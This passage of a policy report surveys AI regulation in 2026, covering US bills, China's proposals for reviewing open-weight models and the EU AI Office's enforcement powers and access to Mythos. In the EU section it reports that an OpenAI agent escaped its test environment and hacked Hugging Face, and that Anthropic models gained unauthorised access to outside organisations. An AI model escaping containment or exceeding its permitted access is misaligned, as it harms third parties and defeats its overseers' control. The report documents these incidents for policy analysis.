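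A larger problem is the computing threshold, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. The new official in charge could raise the threshold but not lower it. The sponsors wanted to spare small companies, arguing in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that small innovators should spend their time building new technology, not dealing with "unnecessary federal red tape". The spending limits already spare most small companies, so Congress could lower the computing threshold without burdening many of them.

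The July version would also have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. It targeted laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Trahan's revised version would not override stricter state laws. Obernolte had not formally joined it by December, so it had no Republican sponsor.

#### The SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts

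Jacobs released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would include civil penalties, emergency powers over dangerous models and due process for companies. A fuller discussion draft followed within two weeks.

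Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before its developer could use it internally or release it. This makes the bill a better response than the other two to the summer's incidents, in which the danger arose before release. Models would also have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

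The draft covers how fast companies develop models as well as access to them. The testing centre could limit how quickly a developer's models improve or how much the developer puts into them, and could require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The draft's main weakness is that most measures would start only after 18 months, although the Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the main rules would apply from September 2028.

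Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, describing it as "commonsense regulations" in a press release that Targeted News Service carried. The bill would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without a licence. If officials did nothing, the model would stay off the market, whereas it would go on sale if they only had the power to block releases. Licensing therefore protects the public better against a danger that an understaffed agency overlooks, but it harms the public more if the agency is merely slow. In China, public chatbots already face a similar risk of delay through registration.

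The government could not recall an open-weight model after publication under any of the bills. Only a test or an approval before release could restrict access to such a model, so the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts would be more effective for open-weight models than the temporary orders in the July FRONTIER Act.

These bills are unlikely to become law soon. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 must be reintroduced in the next one. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

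### Amodei, Sacks and regulatory capture

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan for a law in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. He opposes a general pause. The wait would apply to a company's own use of a model for research, so it would not by itself keep the model from the public.

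Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, usually because those companies helped to write them. Anthropic can more easily afford evaluators and lawyers than a new competitor can, and can better withstand a delay of two or three months. A law that made open-weight models harder to publish would also remove some of the cheapest alternatives to Claude.

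In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Hashim, who wants strict rules, shared Sacks's suspicion that Anthropic was acting in its own commercial interest, but thought it was doing so by asking for too little regulation.

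The charge fits the November plan less well than the October draft. A wait that applies when a company has a much stronger model mainly affects whichever company is ahead, and Anthropic was among the leaders. Start-ups far from the frontier would not trigger it. In September, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Musk, had supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. Their support shows that the idea was not designed to benefit Anthropic alone, but it is weaker evidence that smaller competitors would be treated fairly, since established companies can share an interest in keeping others out.

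How much a law favours large companies depends heavily on its details. Spending thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act would exempt most start-ups. The SAFE AI Act proposes government evaluators, which would stop companies from choosing their own examiners. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set the standards. By that measure, the voluntary accord is more open to capture than Amodei's plan, because it lets six large companies write their own standards and hire their own auditors.

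## China, 2026: proposals to review open models and limits on foreign ones

The models that led the American government to start deciding who gets new AI also changed what Chinese officials feared about AI. Since 2023 China had required companies to register public chatbots before launch, but a company could publish a model's weights without a separate review. In 2026 legal scholars and the Commerce Ministry began to discuss reviewing the strongest models before release, or keeping them in China. In October these proposals were still advice and drafts, and Chinese companies were still publishing some of their best models. Meanwhile, the authorities had acted against an unofficial route that people in China used to reach American models.

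### How Mythos looked from Beijing

Chinese policymakers had concentrated on immediate harms such as deepfakes and dangers to children, according to Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), an AFP report. The hacking ability of the leading models then changed how they saw the danger. Brian Tse, head of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told AFP that the government sees AI as "something closer to electricity or the automobile", very useful and manageable through regulation. But he said that recent jumps in ability and several high-profile incidents had made AI a higher priority.

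Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers caught up. Repairs to Linux eventually protect Chinese servers too, but Chinese companies could not officially use Mythos to check their own programs because Anthropic does not offer its models in China. Chinese authorities feared that Washington might use the model against Chinese interests, according to two people cited in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said the country needed to develop its own Mythos.

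As an example of what was at stake, AFP cites Californian programmers who reported using AI to make a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one victim to the next. They said that if anyone released it, it could easily take over millions of accounts on WeChat, the app that much of China uses for messages and payments.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

In mid-September Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence and secret police agency, set out six AI risks in the journal of the internet regulator, the CAC. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that political security came first. All six, in the order in which Martin mentions them, are:

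- threats to political, institutional and ideological security, for instance when "hostile forces" use AI to invent political rumours cheaply and in bulk;
- cyberattacks, with models finding flaws and completing complex hacking tasks at a speed that endangers critical infrastructure;
- espionage and leaks of data;
- American technology controls and alleged monopolistic practices;
- decisions by algorithms in "social governance";
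- the effect of AI on military operations.

Chen Yixin cited two American models, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber abilities. He did not allege that anyone had used either against China, and he did not discuss China's own hacking operations.

His list keeps the old priority and adds a danger that the old rules handle badly. Registration works fairly well against political rumours because they have to spread through apps that the state supervises. But a hacker doesn't need an audience, and one who runs a published model on private machines to break into a power company doesn't use a registered service.

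Chen Yixin complained that AI was lowering the skill and cost needed for an attack. Open models lower them for more people than gated ones do, but he criticised foreign "closed-source ecosystems" rather than open models, and called AI an "international public good". His complaint was partly about who had the dangerous models.

The day after his article appeared, the CAC released a new version of its AI governance framework. According to Martin, it focuses on autonomous agents and embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) and treats loss of control as a core risk. Like the 2025 version, it is guidance and is not legally binding on companies.

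### Three tiers for open models

The most detailed proposal on open weights came from Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, who presented it in May at a roundtable of experts held by the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court. A summary of the roundtable appeared under the title 人工智能时代开源治理的法律回应 ("Legal responses to open-source governance in the age of AI"). *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) sets out Chen's proposal.

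| Technology | What Chen Bing proposed |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | The developer files with a regulator |
| Strategic and frontier | A security assessment and "substantive" export controls |
| Core technology bearing on national security | In principle no open release, or a limited one within a strictly controlled scope |

Reuters describes the strictest treatment as a bar on public release or a restriction to domestic use. For open-weight models, either would deny access to most people in China as well as abroad, because a published file does not stay in one country. Restricting a model to domestic use would have to mean giving the weights only to approved organisations, such as a state bank or a military laboratory, under rules on copying.

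The scheme is scholars' advice and has no legal force, although a court hosted the discussion. The Supreme People's Court's own opinion on AI disputes, issued on 7 September, favours open-source developers. People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) ("People first, AI for good") explains that judges should grant them suitable exemptions from liability. A developer that releases a code module for free and openly describes its functions and security risks may not have to pay for infringement. China could adopt both measures, since the opinion deals with liability after harm and Chen Bing's scheme with who may publish. But a judge following the opinion would encourage the kind of release that a security review might delay.

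Sorting models into tiers would be hard. Huang Li, another Chinese scholar whom Cheung and Wang cite, proposes something closer to a test. Huang's "negative list" would bar developers from publishing a model's weights if people could use the model to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or could use its published parameters to find system vulnerabilities. The weapons criterion might cover few models. Read literally, the vulnerability criterion would cover a great many, since even small, cheap models can now find some flaws in software. A workable rule would have to be based on how much risk a model adds to what already exists.

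Liu Dayiheng, who leads development of Alibaba's Qwen models, raised a different problem in November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. He accepted that open models are harder to secure than closed ones, but argued that in grading models by ability "we may overlook a model's potential", according to Zhejiang Online's *全球开源领军者的“中国之约”* (2026). A model that fails a hacking test at release might pass it six months later, after someone has retrained it or connected it to better tools. Liu concluded that limits on the model would not be enough without laws, industry rules and infrastructure. A tiered system would regulate his employer, although his objection could support a stricter system as easily as a looser one.

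The idea has nevertheless spread beyond law journals. By late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the reasoning behind tiers to a general audience. According to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) ("Strengthen risk awareness, ensure security and controllability"), the chair's statement from that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai also favoured exploring "classified and graded management" of AI. That phrase doesn't commit officials to reviewing open weights. They could grade AI by its uses, as the EU does with medical devices or hiring software, without restricting the publication of models.

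### The Commerce Ministry's talks

In June and early July the Commerce Ministry, which oversees exports, held a series of meetings with Chinese technology companies. Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai (also called Zhipu) attended, as did officials from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. Three people familiar with the meetings described them to Reuters, without giving their names. They said the participants discussed:

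- limits on foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, both closed and open, including models not yet released;
- treating leaks or theft of proprietary AI technology as an offence under the national security law;
- new restrictions on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups.

The scope of the limits was unsettled, and two of the sources said they might apply only to future models. Reuters could not establish how the limits would work or whether they would take effect. The Commerce Ministry, the NDRC and the three companies did not answer its questions.

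The meetings fit a wider effort to keep Chinese AI at home. In April the state planner ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. In early June the government tightened its rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. Limits on models would go beyond these controls on ownership by restricting who may use the technology. Foreign businesses that had built products on cheap Chinese models would probably face higher costs.

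ByteDance could fairly easily apply such a limit to its flagship Doubao model, since it runs Doubao on its own computers and could refuse foreign accounts without affecting Chinese users. Z.ai cannot do this with a model like GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download.

Chinese companies continued to release open models after the talks. Moonshot, which Reuters did not name among the companies present, launched Kimi K3 nine days after the Reuters report and published the weights later that month. Alibaba, which attended the talks, released the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 Max in August and then published its weights. Either officials had not decided on limits or they did not consider these models dangerous enough to restrict.

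### The October draft

In October the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 technologies, with rules that cover some AI models. The draft exempts access through an API. The American order of June, by contrast, restricted foreigners' use of two hosted models even though the weights never left Anthropic's computers.

The exemption makes sense if Beijing mainly wants to keep the technology itself. A company in Jakarta can pay to query a model in Hangzhou, but it can't inspect the weights, alter them or keep using them after the developer closes its account. China earns revenue and keeps control of the technology, though a rival could still use distillation. The exemption does little about misuse, since a foreign criminal could seek help with an attack through the same API, and the developer's own safeguards would have to stop it.

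DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, completed a registration for open release, so a company could still publish weights after registering. The process gives officials a record of what companies publish and a chance to object beforehand. Registration alone does not show that anyone tested the models for dangerous abilities. China's older registration for chatbots began with light requirements for algorithms and later became demanding, so developers have some reason to watch how this one changes.

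### ChatGPT and Claude through resellers

ChatGPT and Claude have never been officially available in China, but many users there bought access from resellers. A reseller typically holds accounts outside China, takes requests from Chinese customers through its own website or app, and passes them to the American model. In August the authorities acted against resellers of both services.

Resellers bypass the registration system. Their customers use a model that officials have never tested, through a service with no filing number, and may get answers about Chinese politics that no registered chatbot would give. Resellers also put data at risk. An engineer who asks Claude to repair a company's software has to send it some of the code, which both the reseller and the American developer may be able to read. Chen Yixin warned about this kind of leak a month later.

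Some companies had already decided on their own to limit foreign models. Around the start of July, Alibaba banned Anthropic's Claude products completely, according to the Chinese industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026). The ban applied only to Alibaba, which also sells a competing model.

American developers also exclude Chinese users, but both sides' restrictions can be evaded. In September Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to search autonomously for software flaws and had found several unknown ones in a major security product. Martin reports that Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. If students can do this, a trained intelligence officer presumably can too. Action against resellers is therefore likely to affect ordinary programmers and small firms more than the people either government fears most. Those programmers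 would lose less than they would have in 2023, when no Chinese model came close to GPT-4.

### Whose access each step limits

Reports on China's plans often described them all as a closing of Chinese AI. The steps differ a good deal in whom they affect.

| Step | Standing in October 2026 | People in China | Foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of public chatbots | In force since 2023 | Limited to services that officials accept | Not affected abroad |
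| Action against resellers | Carried out in August | Lose an unofficial route to ChatGPT and Claude | Not affected as users |
| Security review of frontier open models | Scholars' advice | Must wait for the weights | Must wait, and may face export controls |
| No open release of the most sensitive models | Scholars' advice | Only approved organisations might get the weights | Lose the weights |
| Limits raised in the Commerce Ministry's talks | Under discussion | Lose access only where a limit stops open release | The main target |
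| Draft export controls | Draft | Lose access only where a control stops open release | The main target, but can still use an API |

The measures in force mostly limited people in China, while those aimed at foreigners were still proposals. Readers can easily miss this in coverage written for foreigners, who want to know whether they will lose access to Kimi or Qwen.

### What Xi endorsed in July

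On 17 July, the day after Kimi K3 appeared, President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) quotes him urging the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Several newspapers and commentators concluded that China would keep publishing its models.

Xi made four points, and the first two are in tension. The first was to persist in openness and drive innovation, and the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". He wanted AI to remain under human control at all times, with laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency responses to prevent abuse. Xinhua's commentary also quotes him comparing AI to a fast horse that has to run steadily as well as quickly. He also objected to countries putting their own security above that of others, probably referring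 to American technology controls.

His phrase for openness, *kaiyuan kaifang* ("open source and openness"), is also vaguer than the English translation. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* traces it to a 2017 government plan, years before ChatGPT, and finds that state media apply it to datasets, cloud computing and chip designs as well as models. If the phrase is that broad, Xi could keep his promise even if companies held back their best models. The conference chair's statement supports this reading, since in it the chair asked governments to respect companies' "independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property.

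The linguistic point is sound but can be taken too far. In August CCTV's main current-affairs programme opened a report on Kimi K3 with Xi's speech and his encouragement of open source. CCTV's *开源共享赋能创新* (2026) ("Open sharing powers innovation") compares a closed model to a restaurant where customers must come to eat, and an open one to a restaurant that also gives away its ingredients and recipes, and praises Moonshot for publishing the weights. State television would be unlikely to have praised the release if it had understood Xi to be neutral about open frontier models. The speech left room for later limits, but in the summer of 2026 the official mood was clearly favourable to open models.

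### Why the open releases continued

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Webster, a Stanford researcher on Chinese technology policy, notes that the Chinese government could stop a company from publishing weights, by law or otherwise. It did not stop the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not see an unacceptable risk in them. Webster asks why, drawing on a year of conversations with Chinese and foreign experts.

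Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investors and staff, put Chinese technology into products around the world, and undercut the prices of American rivals. They also help China cope with its shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang. A start-up with too few chips to train its next model and serve millions of foreign customers at the same time can let those customers run its current model on their own machines. Chinese chipmakers benefit too, because they can adjust their products to a model whose weights are public.

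Security officials also have reasons to favour open weights. Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei (2026), in *从代码开源到权重开放* ("From open-source code to open weights"), list the defence of sovereignty among China's strategic motives for supporting them. A closed domestic model keeps a ministry's data in the country, but the model's owner can still cut off the ministry's access. A ministry that has the weights can run the model offline on classified documents.

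Webster considers four dangers that might outweigh all this.

#### Dissent

Webster doubts that the Communist Party will clamp down on open models to stop dissidents from using them without censorship, a concern foreign observers often expect it to have. To reach large numbers of people in China, a dissident has to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts, whatever program wrote the message. Published models also have some political discipline trained into them, and the best ones need hardware that can cost millions of dollars. Kimi K3's weights alone, at one byte per parameter, would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

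This broadly fits Chen Yixin's article. His first concern was political security, but the abuse he described was the mass production of rumours, which a cheap hosted chatbot can produce.

#### Cyberattacks

Webster thinks cyber risk could well change Beijing's mind, but it had not done so by August. An American and British government assessment had rated Chinese models well behind the best American ones at hacking. He also argues that China already considered itself very exposed to American spying and sabotage, so a new tool for the United States changes that less than one might expect. The United States has stronger models of its own anyway. An engineer at Zhipu similarly told Cheung and Wang that few others have the computing power to use the largest open models on a threatening scale.

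The argument is weaker for criminals, who can rent computers or use a smaller derivative model, and who don't need a state's resources to extort money from a hospital. Webster allows for this by asking whether some groups have the skill, the machines and the motive to attack China and lack only a better open model. He answers "maybe and maybe not", and probably only the intelligence services could say more.

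#### Biological and chemical weapons

A demonstration, for example in a laboratory, that a model could help someone create a new pathogen might alarm China's leaders. Even then, they could choose something milder than a ban, such as requiring developers to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot voluntarily left out cyberattack material when training a later version of Kimi. Webster argues that officials might consider such measures sufficient, but doesn't argue that they are.

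#### Surprises at the frontier

Webster estimates that the leading open Chinese models are roughly six months behind the leading American ones. Americans would therefore probably encounter any new kind of danger first, which would give Beijing time to block a release or demand a specific safeguard. The NTIA proposed much the same early-warning system for the United States in 2024.

The system is less reliable for Beijing, because an American company might keep an incident in its laboratory secret for months, or disclose it only to Washington. Beijing also gets no warning if Chinese developers take the lead.

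### Is a clampdown near?

Other analysts expected Beijing to act sooner. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told the South China Morning Post that as open models approach the cyber and biological risks of Mythos, "China may make the same calculation as the US". *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) reports his view that Beijing could find such models too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". The Wire China argued that openness had suited Beijing so far but that limits might now be necessary. Some estimates in July suggested that a Chinese laboratory could reach the level of Mythos in as little as four months.

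Webster and Witzke disagree less than their headlines suggest, since both expect officials to intervene if the danger gets bad enough. Witzke thinks a model like Mythos may be enough, while Webster thinks officials would consider who could use it, what they could attack and whether a narrower safeguard would do. A serious incident might lead officials to decide sooner than any benchmark result would. If a gang used a Chinese model to shut down hospitals abroad, China's reputation would suffer even if no Chinese system had been harmed, and Webster compares the likely recriminations to those over Covid.

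Events in the following months give little support to the predictions of an early clampdown. The Wuzhen conference in November took open source as its official theme, and Tencent presented a preview of its Hy4 model, which it had opened fully on release, according to Xinhua's *以开源之钥 启互联新篇* (2026) ("Opening a new chapter with the key of open source"). At the same event, DeepSeek researcher Gao Xi said the company was looking for ways to make open models safer, including limits on what they can do. Companies don't usually work on this if they expect the government to ban open release altogether.

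Some Chinese models may close for ordinary business reasons. Moonshot's technicians told a writer for The Strategist in May that the research team wanted open release, while the marketing team preferred a closed model because it would earn more. Alibaba kept its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model behind an API, held back the weights of Qwen 3.7, and then returned to open release with Qwen 3.8. Webster notes that Alibaba also sought a share of the revenue from other companies that host the model. If that revenue does not cover the cost of training, outside observers could easily mistake the next closed release for the result of an order from Beijing.

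A binding tier system would probably need a new law or regulation. On 31 July, NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi said the government would speed up work on a general AI Law and keep a "dynamic balance" between development and security, according to the same industry digest. He had just praised DeepSeek and Moonshot for their trillion-parameter open models and said Chinese models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide.

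## The European Union, 2026: new enforcement powers and dependence on American models

Most frontier models come from companies outside the EU, so European officials have to both regulate these models and make sure that Europeans can get them. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. By then it had spent months trying to obtain one of those models, Anthropic's Mythos, for the EU's cybersecurity agency.

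### New powers in August

The Act's duties had applied to new models for a year, but until August the Commission had to rely on developers' cooperation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced in June that "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", according to Agence Europe. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills in the procedure:

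1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information.
2. It can evaluate the model, using its own staff or independent experts. It may demand access to the weights, the source code and the machines that run the model, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach. It may also make the developer turn off logging, so that the company can't watch the tests.
3. It can open formal proceedings. The developer then has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.
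4. It fines the developer or closes the case.

The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model without first opening proceedings. It can also order a developer to keep a model off the market if the matter is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

The Commission could order a developer to delay publishing a powerful model's weights if the developer had not assessed whether the model could help with cyberattacks. It would have no infringement to act on if the developer had properly assessed and reduced the risks, however alarming the model. A company might also challenge the power itself, because the regulation relies on two articles of the Act that authorise detailed procedural rules, and a court could decide that blocking a launch goes beyond procedure. Developers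 still do not need a licence, and may release a model if they hear nothing from the Commission.

Few people are available to do this work. The evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety. A report by the group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission may also appoint members of the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, to evaluate models.

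### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 27 July, six days before the new powers began, the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect and loosened other parts of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring software, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those on high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

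It left in place the duties of general-purpose model providers and the Commission's powers over them. The business leaders who had asked in 2025 for a two-year pause therefore got a 16-month delay for high-risk uses, but no delay for frontier models.

The Digital Omnibus strengthened the AI Office by giving it sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's models, so the AI Office supervises both the chatbot and the model. If a Spanish firm builds a tutoring app on the same model, Spanish authorities generally supervise the app. Privacy regulators keep their separate powers under the GDPR, so the Omnibus does not rule out another order like Italy's in 2023.

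### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

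In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Foo reported for Reuters on 31 July that Commission officials were already talking to both companies (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026).

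Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but did not name the companies. The AI Office asked about security, including whether the models ran in environments they could not escape. It also asked about outside evaluation and how developers monitored the use of their models.

The Commission's public tone hardened over the summer. Around the start of enforcement, an official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised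 a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

By mid-October, the reported enforcement steps had not gone beyond requests for information, which do not restrict users' access to a model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the Commission's work on OpenAI and Anthropic an investigation. This is accurate in the ordinary sense, but the Commission can investigate without opening the formal proceedings that lead to a fine.

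### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts disagreed about how these rules apply to a model that breaks out of a supposedly closed test.

A developer can argue that it never meant to test the model in the real world, so the exemption still applies. The Commission can reply that an agent inside Hugging Face's systems was acting in the real world, whatever its developer intended. Euractiv reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act. That gives the Commission's argument some support, though a company may report an incident as a precaution without accepting that the law covers it.

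The outcome may depend largely on whether the model was also on sale in the EU. If it was, its developer already had to reduce systemic risks from its development as well as its use. The exemption is a much stronger defence for an unreleased model. Regnier would not say which versions were available in Europe.

Virkkunen said in October that existing law was enough to deal with rogue systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). If she is wrong, the AI Office can supervise a model only once its developer brings it to market, and a model could do serious damage before then.

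### Five months of asking for Mythos

While the AI Office was preparing to enforce rules on American developers, other European officials were asking one of them, Anthropic, for help. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, and national governments and EU institutions soon pressed the Commission to respond, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

Officials worried first that attackers would use advanced AI models. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* warned that these models could build cyberattack tools in minutes or hours. A major software flaw can sell for more than €1 million on the grey market, while a model needs only computing power to find one. Officials also worried that European defenders would not get the same tools in time to repair their systems.

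The EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) was the main European candidate for access. Anthropic had offered it the model by June, but the American order of 12 June cut ENISA off. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some organisations Anthropic had admitted early, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview.

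Reports differ on what access ENISA had over the summer. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on 7 July that ENISA and other European authorities had gained restricted access after intense lobbying. *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA had only just become able to use Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic had promised it. Bertuzzi may have been referring to the agreement to provide access, or to access to the older Mythos Preview.

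BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that by September ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The EU had obtained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after five months of negotiation, but Anthropic already had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not access.

### Models that are safe and available

European users could not vote for the government that ordered the June shutdown or easily challenge the order. On 7 July, six days after Fable 5 returned, the European Commission presented its response, the *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

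The plan warns that without its own computing power, models and data, Europe will remain a "vulnerable user" of foreign systems "that others can suddenly switch off". It accepts that developers may have good safety reasons to limit access, but criticises them for often not explaining how they choose their partners. Virkkunen said that models with strong cyber abilities "must be safe" and that Europeans "must have access to use them".

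A well-run gated release can serve both aims. If a developer gives a model to ENISA and power grid operators, defenders can use it and the developer knows who they are. A withdrawal under the AI Act serves those aims less well. If the Commission took a hosted model off the EU market because criminals were using it to attack hospitals, a security firm in Lyon would lose the model, while a gang outside the EU could keep using it against Lyon's hospitals. The Commission would need the developer to fix the safeguards everywhere, and a withdrawal would help mainly by pressing the company to do that.

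The Commission also had to negotiate for access with a company that the AI Office would soon be questioning. As of September, this does not seem to have made officials reluctant to enforce the Act or the company reluctant to help. The AI Office sent its requests on 24 August, and ENISA's access to Mythos 5 became public on 10 September. On 16 September Commission President Ursula von der Leyen went further and called for "pacing" frontier models, according to the headline of Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

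### Is Brussels or Washington keeping models out?

Critics of the AI Act argue that it drives models away from the EU. Its duties apply to developers that put a model on the EU market, so a company can avoid them by launching elsewhere first or by not launching in the EU at all. The new emergency power adds the risk that the Commission will block a launch at the last moment.

Regulation seems to have pushed some cooperation away from Brussels, and the best evidence from 2026 concerns testing. Bertuzzi reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers have preferred to have their models evaluated by the UK's AI Security Institute because it has no regulatory power. If the institute helps a developer find a problem, the developer can fix it without giving evidence to a body that could fine it. The Commission wants to test models before they reach the European market, but companies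 dispute whether the Act's rules apply that early. Testing a model in the UK does not prevent its developer from offering it in the EU.

There is weaker evidence that the AI Act has kept models themselves out of the EU. The companies that withheld products between 2023 and 2025 mostly blamed privacy or competition law. In the two most prominent cases of 2026, Mythos Preview and Fable 5, the restrictions came from Anthropic and the US government. Fable 5 returned worldwide as soon as the US government lifted its controls, although the Act's duties for new models were already in force.

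The US government also kept a say in which foreign partners could use Mythos 5, which probably explains part of ENISA's wait. Anthropic's caution may also have contributed, because the Commission had been asking since the spring, before the US had issued any order.

For these models, decisions in Washington and at Anthropic mattered more than the AI Act. That could change now that the Commission can enforce the Act. ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra show that American developers were still willing to work with an EU body after 2 August, but a cybersecurity agency's test account is not evidence of when ordinary customers will get a model. The delay with Mythos 5.1 could reflect the company's caution, American pressure or European law, so it doesn't establish that the Act delays access. Better evidence would be a model that went on general sale in the United States after August and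 reached the EU months later, with the AI Act as the only plausible reason.

Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued instead in the July debate that Europe depends on others mainly for the infrastructure that AI runs on, and that it has strong research but too few companies at the frontier. If she is right, weakening the AI Act would do little to reduce this dependence, because Europe would still lack the chips and data centres.

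### Plans for guaranteed access

The July plan included no new legislation, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. The plan's main proposals on access and European supply are below.

| Proposal | Money or resources | Date | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for structured access | Guidance only | Last quarter of 2026 | Set criteria for which European organisations should get advanced models |
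| Secure testing platform | Participants pay their own costs | Last quarter of 2026 | Let agencies and companies try models on simulated infrastructure |
| EU evaluation capacity | No sum given | 2027 | Test models for cyber and other dangers before release |
| Research on AI for cyber defence | €200 million | By the end of the current EU budget, in 2027 | Develop European security tools |
| Investment in defence technology start-ups | €100 million, partly for cyber and AI | By the end of 2026 | Help European companies grow |
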